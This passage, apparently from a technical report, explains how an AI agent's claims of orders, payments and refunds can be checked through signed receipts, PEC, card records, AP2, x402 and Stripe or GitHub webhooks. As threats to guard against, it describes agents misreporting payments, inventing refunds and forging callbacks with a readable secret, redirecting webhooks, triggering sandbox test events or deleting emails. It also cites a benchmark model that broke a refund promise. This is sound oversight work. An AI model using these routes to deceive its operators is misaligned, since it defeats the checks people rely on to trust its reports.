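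When the supplier's software cannot decrypt an order, it must still return a signed receipt, with the error in the receipt's status field. But the web server should return a success code, because the connection worked. An agent that reads only that code could wrongly report that the order succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Flash made a similar mistake when a tool returned "ok" with an unusable value.

### Walmart's demand

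AS2 messages pass directly between companies, so there is no central operator to count them. Most evidence of how widely companies use AS2 comes from the trade press and EDI software vendors. According to OpenText's *AS2 and Internet EDI*, Walmart announced in September 2002 that it would move its suppliers to AS2. Walmart had so many suppliers that most of the manufacturing industry had to start using internet EDI.

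eWeek's *A New Shipping Route* describes Walmart as the first large retailer to require AS2. Do It Best, a hardware and building-materials group, gave its own suppliers a year to adopt internet EDI. Some suppliers were unhappy about the change, but it also saved money, because the private networks that had carried EDI charged by the character.

Walmart still requires AS2 from suppliers that process more than 5,500 invoices a year, according to Aayu Technologies, another software vendor. It also expects suppliers to return a signed confirmation when it sends them a document. Vendors have reason to exaggerate the importance of AS2, but a supplier could easily check a claim about Walmart's rules. IETF's *AS2 Specification Modernization* (2026) proposed a revision to the standard that May.

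### Why the last sender has an advantage

A supplier using AS2 receives the order before it returns the receipt, so it could read the order, send no receipt and later deny having received the order. Moberg and Drummond require AS2 software to honour every request for a signed receipt, but a dishonest supplier could alter its software. They leave disputes over missing receipts to the trading partners, and expect that a transaction without a required receipt will probably not count as valid. This gives a supplier that wants the sale a reason to send the receipt, but it has no such reason when the message is a complaint or a notice ending the contract.

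If the supplier signed first, it would bear the risk instead, because the operator could keep the receipt and never send the order. Cryptographers call this the fair-exchange problem, because each side wants to be sure it will get the other's item if it gives up its own.

Without a trusted third party, adding more messages cannot guarantee that the supplier gets the order only if the operator gets the receipt, and vice versa. In any sequence of messages that would give both sides what they want, one message must be the first to give either side everything it wanted. If that message lets the supplier read the order, the supplier can stop before the operator has a usable receipt. If it completes the receipt, the operator can stop before the supplier can read the order. *On the Impossibility of Fair Exchange without a Trusted Third Party* (Pagnia and Gärtner, 1999) proves this formally. Some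 protocols work without a third party but accept a small risk of cheating, which they can limit by, for example, hiding which message will be the last.

### Zhou and Gollmann's protocol

Zhou and Gollmann (1996), in *A Fair Non-repudiation Protocol*, use a trusted third party that handles only a key. In the example, the operator A sends an order M to the supplier B with the help of a third party T. A chooses a new secret key K and encrypts the order as C = E(K, M). A also chooses a unique label L to tie the messages together. Sig_A(...) stands for A's signature on what is in the brackets. Leaving out the tags that mark each message's purpose, the protocol runs as follows:

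1. A sends B the label L, the encrypted order C and Sig_A(B, L, C).
2. B returns Sig_B(A, L, C).
3. A sends T the key K with Sig_A(B, L, K).
4. T makes K available together with its own signature, Sig_T(A, B, L, K), and B fetches both.
5. A fetches T's signature.

If B stops after the first step, B has an order it can't read. If A stops after the second, A has B's signature on an encrypted order but can't prove that B could decrypt it. Once A gives T the key, B can read the order and both sides can complete their evidence.

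If B later denies receiving the order, A gives a judge M, C, K and L, along with the signatures of B and T. The judge verifies the signatures and checks that decrypting C with K produces M. B can use A's first signature in the same way to prove where the order came from. Sending T the wrong key would not help A, because the judge would decrypt C to the same nonsense that B did.

T does not need to see the order, but it must be honest, and each side must eventually be able to reach it. If T gave B the key and withheld its signature from A, the exchange would be unfair again. A could also delay the third step for a month to see whether the price rose above $12, so the signed messages should include a deadline for the key. T also takes part in every exchange, which adds delay and expense. *Optimistic Protocols for Fair Exchange* (Asokan, Schunter and Waidner, 1997) describes protocols that avoid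 most of this by bringing in the third party only when one side fails to finish.

T's signature proves that B could have obtained the key, even if B never fetched it. If the proof depended on B fetching the key, B could avoid the evidence by not collecting its mail. PEC makes the same compromise and counts a message as delivered once the recipient can retrieve it.

### Who signs what in PEC

PEC gives the role of trusted third party to mail providers. A decree by Italy's Presidente della Repubblica (2005) set up the system, and the innovation ministry's technical rules, *Decreto 2 novembre 2005* (2005), define the records:

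| Record | Who signs it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance receipt | Sender's provider | The sender submitted the message |
| Take-charge receipt | Addressee's provider | The provider took over the message from the sender's provider |
| Delivery receipt | Addressee's provider | The provider put the message in the addressee's mailbox, and when |
| Non-delivery notice | The provider that reports the problem | Delivery failed or nobody confirmed it in time |

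The addressee signs none of these receipts. The addressee's provider issues the delivery receipt when it puts the message in the mailbox, whether or not anyone reads it. A supplier that receives an unwelcome message therefore can't withhold the receipt. However, a public body may run its own PEC service, which makes it both addressee and signer.

If the agent sends its order by PEC, the owner can look up the supplier's PEC address in Italy's companies register, so she doesn't have to trust the address the agent used. The full delivery receipt contains the original message, so she can read the quantity in a document that the supplier's provider signed. Shorter forms contain only an extract or basic data, such as the sender, addressee, subject and time. An operator who wants useful evidence should therefore have the agent's software request the full form.

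Missing records are also more informative in PEC than in ordinary email. If the sender's provider has received no delivery receipt after 24 hours, it must notify the sender. An agent that claims to have sent a PEC message last week should therefore have either a receipt or a notice. If the agent deleted it, the providers' logs can be used instead. The decree requires providers to keep these logs for 30 months and allows their use as evidence against third parties.

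PEC receipts can't show who was using a mailbox. The Italian government's cybersecurity team, CERT-AGID (2026), reported that attackers used PEC mailboxes more in 2025 to spread malicious campaigns. A supplier's acceptance that arrives by PEC could therefore come from someone who has taken over the supplier's account.

### What the law presumes

In Italy, a message between two certified email (PEC) accounts has the same legal validity as a registered letter with acknowledgement of receipt, according to *Certified Electronic Mail (PEC)* by the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID), which supervises PEC providers. The message counts as delivered even if the addressee never opens the mailbox. The Mantua Chamber of Commerce explains that the delivery receipt triggers a presumption in the Italian Civil Code that the addressee knows of an offer or acceptance once it reaches their address, unless they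 prove that, through no fault of their own, they couldn't have learned of it.

This presumption covers only knowledge, so a supplier who is presumed to know of the order has not necessarily agreed to it. Under the ministry's technical rules, providers also issue receipts regardless of the documents' legal value, so a receipt does not make an invalid contract valid.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS, recognises ordinary and qualified registered delivery services. A court can't reject evidence from an ordinary service merely because it is electronic or because the service isn't qualified. If the service is qualified, the court presumes that the data is intact, that the identified sender sent it, that the identified addressee received it and that the times are accurate. An addressee who disputes these points has to disprove them, whereas a sender who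 used an ordinary service may have to prove them.

PEC is not yet a qualified service. An Italian decree-law of 2018 called for a further decree to bring it into line with eIDAS, according to AgID's *REM Services* (2024). PEC's planned successor is REM (registered electronic mail). In September 2025 the European Union adopted standards for qualified services that emphasise identifying the sender and the addressee. The move to REM has been slow, and Consip, Italy's state purchasing company, was still working on a tender for both PEC and REM in early 2026, as the minutes listed in its *Elenco verbali* show.

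### Millions of mailboxes by law

A delivery receipt mainly benefits the sender. The recipient has to run the software or pay the provider, and the receipt may later be used as evidence against the recipient. Recipients therefore have little reason to offer receipts unless they are required to, which may help explain why few of the services that agents use offer them. Walmart could insist on receipts because its suppliers needed its business. Italian law requires companies, professionals and public bodies to have a PEC account, but an account is optional for private citizens.

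Italian law gave professionals until November 2009 to get a certified email (PEC) address, existing companies until November 2011 and sole traders until the end of June 2013. AgID's *Statistiche sull'utilizzo della PEC* (2025) shows the effect of this duty, giving the number of mailboxes for each two-month period in the early years.

| Legal deadline | Mailboxes in the two months before | Mailboxes in the two months of the deadline | Increase |
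|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, November 2009 | 696,320 | 1,354,003 | 94% |
| Existing companies, November 2011 | 3,112,159 | 4,395,580 | 41% |
| Sole traders, June 2013 | 5,416,535 | 7,070,392 | 31% |

About half of the growth in mailboxes between October 2009 and the end of 2013 came in these three periods, which cover only six of the 50 months. This pattern is hard to explain without the deadlines.

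The number of mailboxes nearly doubled in late 2009, but the number of messages fell slightly, from 45 million to 43 million. Use grew later, from 253 million messages in 2009 to 2.9 billion in 2024, when there were 16.3 million mailboxes. Providers report messages both sent and received, so the totals may count some messages twice.

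## Payment records and receipts

A signed delivery receipt can show that a hotel received an agent's booking. If the agent says it also paid, the checker needs to know whether money moved. With a card payment, the merchant, its payment processor, the card network (such as Visa or Mastercard) and the cardholder's and merchant's banks each record part of the transaction.

### From approval to refund

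Suppose an agent books a hotel room for its owner and pays with her card.

| Stage | What happens | Who records it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The hotel's processor asks the owner's bank, through the card network, to approve the payment. The bank approves and usually puts a hold on the amount | Processor, network and owner's bank |
| Capture | The hotel tells its processor to collect the money, perhaps days later | Hotel and processor |
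| Settlement | The owner's bank pays through the network, and the hotel's bank credits the hotel after fees | Network and both banks |
| Refund | The hotel tells its processor to send money back, and the banks settle in the other direction | Hotel and processor first, both banks later |

An approval means the bank will allow the payment, not that anyone has paid. If the hotel never captures the money, the hold expires and the owner pays nothing. An agent that sees "approved" and reports "paid" has skipped two stages. Hotels and car-hire companies also often capture a different amount from the one the bank approved, because they don't know the final bill when the customer books.

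Refunds have a similar gap. A processor may list a refund as issued as soon as the hotel requests it, but the owner's bank can take a week or more to credit her account. During that time, the hotel's claim that it has refunded her and her claim that she has received nothing can both be true. The refund can also fail, for example if she has closed the account. If the hotel cancels the payment before capture, the hold disappears and her final statement may list neither a payment nor a refund.

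A missing credit therefore becomes stronger evidence over time that the agent never made the refund. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of an agent's refund claims are true, and that 30% of real refunds reach the customer's statement within three days and 99% within 15. If no credit has arrived after three days, the probability that the agent made the refund falls only to 86%. After 15 days, it falls to 8%. Bonnie, the simulated customer who never got her $3.50 in Vending-Bench, would have needed to wait before a missing credit on her statement was strong evidence that the model had not kept its promise.

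### Receipt images and AI-made fakes

Like a screenshot, a receipt image that the agent supplies is weak evidence. Some employees already use AI to fake receipts for expense claims. AppZen, which sells software for checking such claims, found no AI-generated receipts among the fakes it detected in March 2025. ICAEW's *Expenses fraud* (2025) puts the share at about 14%, an AppZen figure that the Financial Times reported in October 2025. By mid-May 2026 the share had reached 70.8%, according to CTMfile's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*.

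These percentages are shares of the fakes, not of all receipts. AppZen's co-founder says fakes are still an extremely small percentage of the receipts employees submit. The AI share could rise without any increase in total fraud if people who used to edit templates switched to AI. TechFinitive's *Real vs fake receipts* reports that AppZen caught 1,471 AI-generated receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies over the 14 months. The receipts totaled $148,143, or about $100 each.

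Emburse, another vendor of expense software, reports a much higher figure in *AI-Generated Receipts Are Here. Expense Controls Need to Catch Up* (2026). In its survey, 34% of business professionals in the US and UK admitted to having used AI to make a fake receipt for a business expense. Emburse counted anyone who had ever done it, including people whose employers never noticed, while AppZen counted only what its software caught. Some respondents may also have been replacing a lost receipt for a real purchase, since only 19% said they had used a fake to get back more than they spent. Both companies benefit if employers worry about fake receipts.

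This evidence concerns people who used AI, not agents that faked receipts on their own initiative. A checker who gives an agent's receipt image no weight may still find an order number or a date in it that she can look up elsewhere.

### Emails, processor records and bank statements

A receipt emailed by the merchant is better evidence than an image, provided the owner checks the DKIM signature and knows that the signing domain belongs to the merchant or its payment service. But many merchants send this email when the customer places the order, so it may show the expected price rather than the captured amount. If the merchant later emails a cancellation notice, an agent with access to the mailbox can delete it.

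The processor's record contains the captured and refunded amounts, with their times and statuses. The checker should fetch it directly, with credentials the agent can't use. Processors work for merchants, so an airline can look up every refund its agent claims to have made, but a traveller whose agent booked a hotel usually has no access to the hotel's processor. Processors also send merchants automatic payment notifications, which the merchant must authenticate by the methods described under webhook callbacks.

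The bank's statement is the best evidence that money left the owner's account or came back. She should log in to the bank and get it herself. The statement gives few details of the purchase. It lists an amount, a date and a merchant name, which may be that of a parent company or a payment service, but not the room or the guest.

### Why only the bank can check a chip card

A chip card produces cryptographic evidence for each payment, called a cryptogram. It works as follows:

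1. The card and the bank that issued it share a secret key. From this key and a counter that goes up with every payment, the card derives a new key K for the payment.
2. The shop's terminal sends the card the details of the payment, including a random number n.
3. The card computes the cryptogram t = MAC(K, details, n, counter).
4. The terminal sends the cryptogram and the details through the network to the bank, which derives the same K, repeats the computation and compares the results.

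The details normally include the amount, currency, date, transaction type and terminal country. If somebody changes $240 to $264 on the way to the bank, the cryptograms no longer match. The counter and the random number let the bank detect a reused cryptogram. The standard details don't include the shop's name or the goods, and the cryptogram covers the amount the shop asked the bank to approve, not the amount it later captures.

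The public can't verify a cryptogram because, as with any MAC, that requires the secret key. The bank has the key and could have computed a matching cryptogram itself, so a customer who denies making a payment has to trust the bank's records and the people who inspect them. (Many cards also make a digital signature that the terminal can verify with a public key. Terminals use it to reject counterfeit cards, and the customer doesn't receive it.)

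Agents mostly shop online, where no terminal reads the card's chip. Card networks instead provide tokens, numbers that stand in for the real card number. The token often comes with a one-time cryptogram, which the network or the bank checks with a secret key. The owner still has no cryptographic evidence that she can verify or show to anyone else.

### AP2: mandates and receipts

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Under AP2, the user, the merchant and the payment processor add digital signatures that others can verify. The protocol's documentation assumes that nobody can reliably stop malicious text from manipulating an agent, so AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker.

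The current version, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, would handle the hotel booking like this:

1. The hotel signs a checkout, which lists the room and the price of $240.
2. The agent prepares two mandates. The checkout mandate authorises the purchase, and the payment mandate authorises a payment of $240 to the hotel.
3. The owner approves both on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no language model, which signs them for her.
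4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the owner's wallet service, which checks it and supplies a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the hotel. The hotel checks the mandate and asks its processor to charge the card.
6. The processor signs a payment receipt, and the hotel signs a checkout receipt.

If the owner will be away, she can sign limits in advance, such as a maximum price and a list of allowed hotels. The agent then signs the final mandates with its own key, and the hotel and the wallet service check them against her limits.

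Hashes link these records. Both mandates contain the hash of the hotel's signed checkout, and each receipt contains the hash of the mandate it was issued for. In a dispute, a checker verifies the signatures and recomputes the hashes. If the signatures are valid and the hashes match, the mandates can serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw".

The records everyone saw may not match what happened to the money. AP2's *Payment Mandate* describes a payment receipt that contains a status ("Success" or "Error"), a time, a payment number and the hash of the mandate. The receipt has no field for an amount, a capture or a refund. A checker can find the $240 in the mandate, but if the hotel captures $264 the next day, the receipt stays the same. The receipt may include confirmation numbers from the processor and the network, which would help the checker ask them about the payment.

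The user's signature can be produced in two ways. In one, the user signs with a credential issued by an outside organisation. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after the user approves. The signed authority is then a statement by that company, which might have an interest in a dispute. AP2 requires the company to keep this key away from the agent. It also allows one company to play several or all of the roles, so receipts from different roles may not come from independent sources.

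The processor sends its receipt to both the agent and the wallet service, so the owner may be able to get a copy the agent has not handled. The hotel returns the checkout receipt only to the agent. AP2 says an automated way to request the checkout mandate from the agent or merchant would be very useful, but this version doesn't define one.

Most publicly documented uses of AP2 are demonstrations. Its sample programs simulate payment providers and don't move money. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for authentication standards, which is still developing specifications for purchases by agents.

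Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which lets agents buy from online shops, is already in use, though Rijo (2026) reported in *Explaining UCP* in September that only 26 sites had adopted it. In November 2026, Google extended UCP checkout to Canada, where shoppers pay with Google Pay, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Brings UCP Direct Checkout To AI Mode In Canada* (2026). A purchase through UCP is not evidence that anybody signed a mandate, because AP2 is an optional extension that becomes active only when both the shop and the platform support it.

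### x402: signed offers and public transfers

x402 is a protocol for paying for web requests, typically with digital currency on a blockchain. Its name comes from 402, the web's status code for "Payment Required". An agent requests a page or a service, and the server answers with the price. The agent then repeats the request with a signed payment authorisation, and the server returns the result and a settlement response, as the second version of the x402 specification describes.

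The signature on the authorisation comes from the key to a digital wallet. If the agent controls the wallet, the signature shows that the agent authorised the payment, but not that its owner approved it.

x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts* extension adds signatures from the seller. When the seller's server quotes a price, it signs an offer containing the requested web address, the amount, the seller's payment address and an expiry time. After payment, it signs a receipt containing the web address, the payer's wallet address, the blockchain network and the time.

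The receipt contains no amount. The seller can include the hash that identifies the payment on the blockchain, but the default setting leaves it out for privacy. The software for checking a receipt compares the receipt's web address, network, payer and time with the offer and the client's wallet. If a hotel's server had signed one offer at $240 and another at $264 for the same web address, the receipt could match either.

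The server signs the receipt automatically when it returns a success code after payment, and the receipt contains no hash of what the server returned. An empty page could therefore produce the same receipt as a completed booking, so the documentation overstates the evidence by describing the receipt as proof of delivery.

The blockchain provides better evidence of the payment, because anyone can look up a transfer's amount and the two wallet addresses. If the receipt includes the transaction hash, the checker can find the transfer directly. Otherwise she has to search for transfers from the agent's wallet to the address in the signed offer, and it may be hard to tell which is the right one if the agent often buys from the same seller. A refund would usually appear as a separate transfer in the other direction.

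The checker also has to establish that the signing key belongs to the seller, for example by looking it up on the seller's website. If the seller later removes the key, a new checker can't find it there, much as with an old DKIM key. Software for signed offers and receipts is already available, but these are optional in x402, so an x402 payment may leave no signed receipt.

### What the card networks add

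Visa and Mastercard have adapted their existing systems for agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay provides tokens for registered agents, which can help link a payment to a particular agent. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs its web requests so that a shop can tell it apart from other automated visitors. The signature can help the shop identify the agent, but it doesn't show that the shop received payment.

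Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* that Google's Gemini assistant began offering card payments to users in the United States in November 2026, using Visa and Mastercard tokens. The banks and networks record these payments in the usual way.

Mastercard and Google have also developed Verifiable Intent, a standard for recording what a user authorised an agent to do. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* calls the resulting record a "tamper-proof log", but like any signed log, it could be incomplete. Verifiable Intent has also gone to the FIDO Alliance, where members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group working on payments.

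| | What the user signs | What the merchant signs | Where the money appears | State in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Mandates for one purchase, or limits within which the agent signs | The checkout and its receipt; the processor signs the payment receipt | Records of the processor, network and banks | Version 0.2, with samples that imitate payments |
| x402 | A payment authorisation, though the agent may hold the key | With the extension, an offer with an amount and a receipt without one | The blockchain | Protocol available; signed receipts optional |
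| Card-network schemes | With Verifiable Intent, the authority given to the agent; a token alone contains no signature from the user | Nothing new; the merchant sends an ordinary receipt | Records of the network and banks | Token payments in use; FIDO work on Verifiable Intent continues |

### A $240 payment that became $264

Suppose everyone involved in a hotel payment used AP2, and the agent reports, "I paid the hotel $240." The hotel had quoted $240, and the bank had approved that amount. The hotel then added $24 in local tax, got approval for the difference and captured $264. Two days later, it refunded the full amount.

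| Record | What it contains | What the owner can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt image from the agent | $240 paid | Almost nothing beyond the agent's claim |
| Hotel's signed email, sent at booking | Total of $240 | The hotel quoted or expected $240 |
| AP2 mandates and receipts | $240 authorised, status "Success" | She approved $240, and the processor accepted the payment mandate |
| Bank's authorisation record | $240, then a further $24 | The bank allowed the hotel to collect up to $264 |
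| Processor's record | $264 captured, $264 refunded | The hotel collected $264 and asked for all of it to go back |
| Bank statement | $264 out, later $264 in | The money left her account and returned |

The signed email and the AP2 records are genuine and appear to support the agent's report, but an owner who relied on them would not learn about the extra $24 or the refund. The agent may have been honest, if it reported the price it saw before the hotel added the tax.

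The bank statement can also mislead her. If she searches it for $240, she finds nothing and may conclude that the agent never paid. If she compares her balance before the booking with her balance two weeks later, the payment and refund cancel out, so she may conclude that nothing happened. She needs to look for payments to the hotel around the booking date, whatever the amount.

The refund probably means somebody cancelled the booking, but the statement doesn't show whether the hotel or the agent did. The hotel might also have refunded her by mistake or as compensation and kept the room for her. To find out, she has to ask the hotel whether she still has a reservation.

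None of these records shows whether the room was the one she requested. The bank and the network never received a description of the room. The AP2 checkout can list a room, but the agent chose that room and prepared the mandates. If she had asked for a quiet room with two beds and then approved "Deluxe room, two nights", her signature would show that she accepted the deluxe room, but not that it was quiet or had two beds. To check that, she would have to compare her original request with the hotel's description of the room.

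## Webhook callbacks

When an event occurs, a service can send an HTTP request, called a webhook or callback, to an address its customer has chosen. A payment processor can report each payment or refund this way, so the merchant doesn't have to wait for a bank statement. Code-hosting sites and text-messaging services offer webhooks too, so a business can use them to check much of what its agents claim to have done.

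Suppose an airline's agent makes refunds through the payment processor Stripe, and the airline's finance team checks the agent's work on a separate server. When the agent requests a $686 refund, Stripe's response goes to the agent's software, so the finance team sees only what the agent reports of it. Stripe also sends a callback directly to the finance team's server. If the agent misreads the response or invents a refund, the server still receives only what Stripe sends. Callbacks can also reveal a refund that the agent made but never reported. The passenger awaiting the refund gets no callback, because Stripe sends them to the businesses that use it.

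The server has to be reachable from the internet, so anyone who knows its address, including the agent, can send it a request that looks like a callback. The server therefore needs a way to tell Stripe's requests from forgeries.

### How Stripe authenticates a callback

When the airline registers the server's address, known as an endpoint, Stripe generates a secret key K for it and shows K to the airline. Stripe documents the rest of the procedure. With a simplified message, it works like this:

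1. Stripe writes the body of the message, `{"id":"evt_42","type":"refund.created","amount":68600}`. The amount is in cents.
2. It joins the current time in seconds, a full stop and the body into one string, which begins `1798765432.{"id":"evt_42"`.
3. It computes a MAC of this string, HMAC-SHA256(K, string).
4. It sends the body, with the time and the MAC in a header.
5. The server joins the time from the header to the body exactly as it arrived, computes the MAC with its own copy of K, and rejects the message if the two MACs differ.
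6. The server compares the time in the header with its own clock. Stripe's software rejects messages more than five minutes old unless the customer changes the limit.

HMAC is a common way to build a MAC from a hash function H. It derives two values, K₁ and K₂, from the key K, hashes K₁ together with the message m, then hashes K₂ together with the result: HMAC(K, m) = H(K₂ ‖ H(K₁ ‖ m)), where ‖ joins strings.

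A failed check is only weak evidence of forgery. The most common cause, according to Stripe's *Manage webhook endpoints*, is that the server has the wrong secret. Some web software also reformats the body before the check, and removing a single space changes the MAC.

The time limit stops the agent from resending a copy of Monday's callback on Thursday, since the agent can't update the time without K. A copy sent within five minutes would still pass, so the server should also keep a list of the event IDs it has already seen. It needs this list anyway because Stripe occasionally sends an event twice. The time in a callback is when Stripe signed the message, which can be later than the refund itself. If Monday's callback doesn't get through, Stripe signs each new attempt afresh, so a genuine callback can arrive on Wednesday with Wednesday's time.

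### GitHub, Standard Webhooks and public keys

The code-hosting site GitHub uses a simpler scheme. A software company might use its callbacks to check an agent's claim that it merged a code change. GitHub's *Validating webhook deliveries* explains that the MAC covers only the body and no timestamp, so a callback from March would still pass the check in June. GitHub gives each delivery an identifier, but in a header that the MAC doesn't cover, so anyone who replays a callback can change it. To detect a replay, the server has to compare the contents with earlier callbacks. GitHub also sends no MAC if the customer hasn't set a secret, so a server that checks the MAC only when there is one would accept any forgery that omits it.

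Standard Webhooks is an attempt to reduce such differences between providers. In *8th December 2023*, Willison (2023) called version 1.0.0 a "loose specification". Standard Webhooks' *The Webhook Standard* lists OpenAI among the companies with compatible software. The message authentication code (MAC) covers a message number, the time and the body. According to Glean's *Webhook delivery*, the message number stays the same when the sender retries, and receivers must set a time limit but can choose its length.

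A sender can also use a public-key signature, which Standard Webhooks marks v1a (the MAC is v1). Nordic APIs' *Creating industry standard webhooks with standard webhooks* gives an example of a notification that carries both because the sender needs non-repudiation. The software company Starbridge signs every callback with v1a.

| Scheme | What the MAC or signature covers | Who could have made it |
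|---|---|---|
| Stripe | Time and body | Stripe or the receiver |
| GitHub | Body | GitHub or the receiver |
| Standard Webhooks, v1 | Message number, time and body | The sender or the receiver |
| Standard Webhooks, v1a | Message number, time and body | The sender only |

Sending both v1 and v1a signatures doesn't prevent forgery if the receiver's software accepts either, because an agent that has the shared secret could forge a message with a valid v1 signature and leave out v1a. A checker worried about this should require v1a.

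An outsider also needs to know whose public key it is. Turnkey's *Verify signatures* gives a web address where anyone can fetch the digital-wallet company's keys without logging in. According to CHIP's *Webhook signatures*, the payment provider includes each webhook's key in that webhook's record. An outsider might therefore have to take the merchant's word that the key is CHIP's. A valid signature may not cover the whole message. Turnkey doesn't sign the headers that contain the customer's organisation number and the event type, so a server shouldn't rely on them.

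Few providers offer public-key signatures. Of the webhooks surveyed in ngrok's *Get webhooks secure it depends a field guide to webhook security*, 65% used HMAC, 16% had no authentication, and fewer than 10% used public-key signatures. ngrok attributes the low use of public-key signatures to the difficulty of replacing keys. ngrok sells tools for handling webhooks and chose which ones to examine, so these shares may not hold for webhooks in general, but the gap between HMAC and public-key signatures is large.

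### Servers that skip the check

A MAC protects only a receiver that checks it. There seems to be no published measurement of how often receivers skip the check. ngrok's survey covers only what providers offer.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts ten security advisories about callbacks that OpenClaw, a framework for running AI agents, accepted without verifying a signature. The advisories involved connections to Slack, Discord, Twilio and other services. This count doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many installations were affected or how many similar programs have the same flaw.

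Often the software skipped the check for requests that came from the same machine or through a proxy, a program that passes on requests from elsewhere. This is convenient for testing, but on a live server all outside requests may come through a proxy, so the software never checks any of them. The danger for a checker is greater if the agent runs on the same machine as the server, because the agent's own requests would also skip the check. For Twilio, the bypass was a documented option that the instructions described as "less secure". The fixes made the check apply to every request.

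A server is safer if it refuses every callback when no secret is set. The messaging system in *Two-Path Status Verification for Outbound Enterprise Messaging Pipelines* (2026) accepts a callback only if the account number is correct, a secret is set and the MAC is valid.

### A secret with two holders

A valid callback can convince the finance team but not an outsider, because the airline also holds K. If the passenger complains that she never got her $686, she has no reason to trust a callback that the airline could have forged.

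GitHub publishes a test secret, "It's a Secret to Everybody", with the correct MAC for the message "Hello, World!", so that programmers can test their code. Any reader can use the same secret to compute a valid MAC for a message GitHub never sent.

If the agent can read the secret K, the finance team has the same problem as the passenger. The agent could send the server a callback for a refund it never made, and the check would succeed. K might be in a settings file on the server. Stripe's website also shows K to a logged-in user who clicks a button, so an agent that can use the airline's browser session could copy it. A coding agent that set up the webhook has probably seen K, because Stripe's API returns it when a program creates an endpoint. Stripe's *Create a webhook endpoint* includes a sample response for looking up an existing endpoint, which contains the address but not K.

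If an agent set up the webhook, a person should replace the signing secret afterwards. Stripe lets the customer keep the old secret active for up to seven days so there is time to update the server. The agent could still forge callbacks during that time, so the finance team should make the old secret expire at once.

An agent that can't read K may still be able to change the endpoint. Stripe's `webhook_write` permission lets a program create and change endpoints. An agent with this permission could redirect the callbacks to its own server, or stop them before making a refund it wanted to hide. It could also read events about customers and payments that it otherwise couldn't see. An agent doesn't need the permission to make refunds, and Stripe advises avoiding it where possible and protecting any key that has it as an administrative credential.

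Test events can also produce a misleading callback. Stripe gives developers a sandbox, a copy of the service in which no money moves, and a command that triggers test events there. An agent could use this command to make Stripe send a correctly authenticated callback about an imaginary refund. Stripe uses different secrets for test and live events, so a server that has only the live secret will reject test events. But a programmer may have given the server both secrets so that one address can handle either kind of event. The finance team should give its live server only the live secret and check that each event is marked as live.

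The finance team can also treat the callback only as a prompt to look up the refund at Stripe. For this it needs its own read-only key, which the agent can't use. A forged callback would then achieve little, because Stripe would have no matching refund. One of Stripe's code samples, for companies with several accounts, doesn't verify signatures but fetches the current record from Stripe before acting. The team still has to compare the order number, because an agent that invented a refund could cite another passenger's real refund.

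Looking up the refund also gives more recent information than the event does. Stripe doesn't change an event after creating it, so an event that describes a refund as successful stays the same if the refund later fails. Events can also arrive out of order. However, some of the refund record may come from the agent. If the agent attached the note "approved by supervisor" to the refund, Stripe would store and send the note without checking whether it was true.

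Public-key signatures would solve the forgery problem more directly. An agent that read every file on the finance team's server would find only the provider's public key, which it couldn't use to sign anything. An agent that could also change the files could substitute its own key. The airline could also show the signed message to the passenger. But Stripe and GitHub authenticate their callbacks with MACs, and a customer can't add a signature on the provider's behalf.

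### When no callback arrives

Stripe keeps trying to deliver a live event for up to three days, with increasing gaps between attempts. If an event hasn't arrived after an hour, that may mean only that the server was down when Stripe first tried. In the sandbox, Stripe tries three times over a few hours. The attempts stop if the customer disables or deletes the endpoint.

If no callback arrives within three days, that is strong evidence against a refund, provided the endpoint was working. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the agent's refund claims are true and that a working endpoint receives 99.9% of callbacks within three days. If none arrives, the probability that the agent made the refund falls to about 1%. But if there is a 20% chance that somebody misconfigured the endpoint and it received nothing, the probability falls only to 64%. The finance team can usually find out whether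 the endpoint was working by looking for callbacks about other refunds from the same days.

It can also ask Stripe for a list of events from the past 30 days, including those Stripe failed to deliver. It should ask for all refund events, not just the failed deliveries, because Stripe would have recorded the deliveries as successful if the agent had redirected the callbacks to its own server and that server had accepted them.

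Even the full list can be incomplete, because in rare cases Stripe fails to create an event. Stripe calls these events "irrecoverable" and reports the failure on the customer's dashboard and to any endpoint subscribed to such notices. The refund itself may still exist, so Stripe recommends looking up the affected record directly.

*Two-Path Status Verification for Outbound Enterprise Messaging Pipelines* describes a system that does this routinely. Callbacks update a company's records of the messages it has sent, while a scheduled program finds records that have stopped updating and requests their status from the messaging provider. Another program alerts an administrator if the problem lasts. The airline could use a similar program to look up in Stripe every refund the agent had reported that day, whether or not a callback had arrived. To find refunds the agent hadn't reported, the program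 would also have to fetch Stripe's complete list of refunds and compare it with the agent's.

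## Signed API responses and proofs from encrypted sessions

When an airline's agent asks a payment processor to refund $686, the processor answers over an encrypted connection. The agent's software can save the answer and show it to the passenger, but she has little reason to believe it. As with a callback authenticated with a shared secret, only the party that received the answer can be sure it is genuine. The passenger could check the answer herself if the processor signed it. Without a signature, the airline can still prove what the processor sent, but with much more work.

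### Why a saved HTTPS response proves little

Web services normally send their responses over HTTPS, which protects them with Transport Layer Security (TLS). A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the server presents a certificate for its domain name and uses the matching private key to prove that the certificate is its own. The two sides also agree on secret session keys, which both then use to encrypt their messages and to compute a message authentication code (MAC) for each one.

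These MACs let the agent's software check that an "accepted" came from the processor, but they can't prove it to the passenger. The *FAQ* for TLSNotary, a tool for getting around this problem, explains that the user's side could change the data and compute a new MAC with the shared key. The agent could record a real connection in which the processor answered "declined", change the word to "accepted" and encrypt it again. The recording would still contain the processor's genuine certificate and signature, but the signature covers only the handshake, which ended before the processor answered.

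### How a server signs a response

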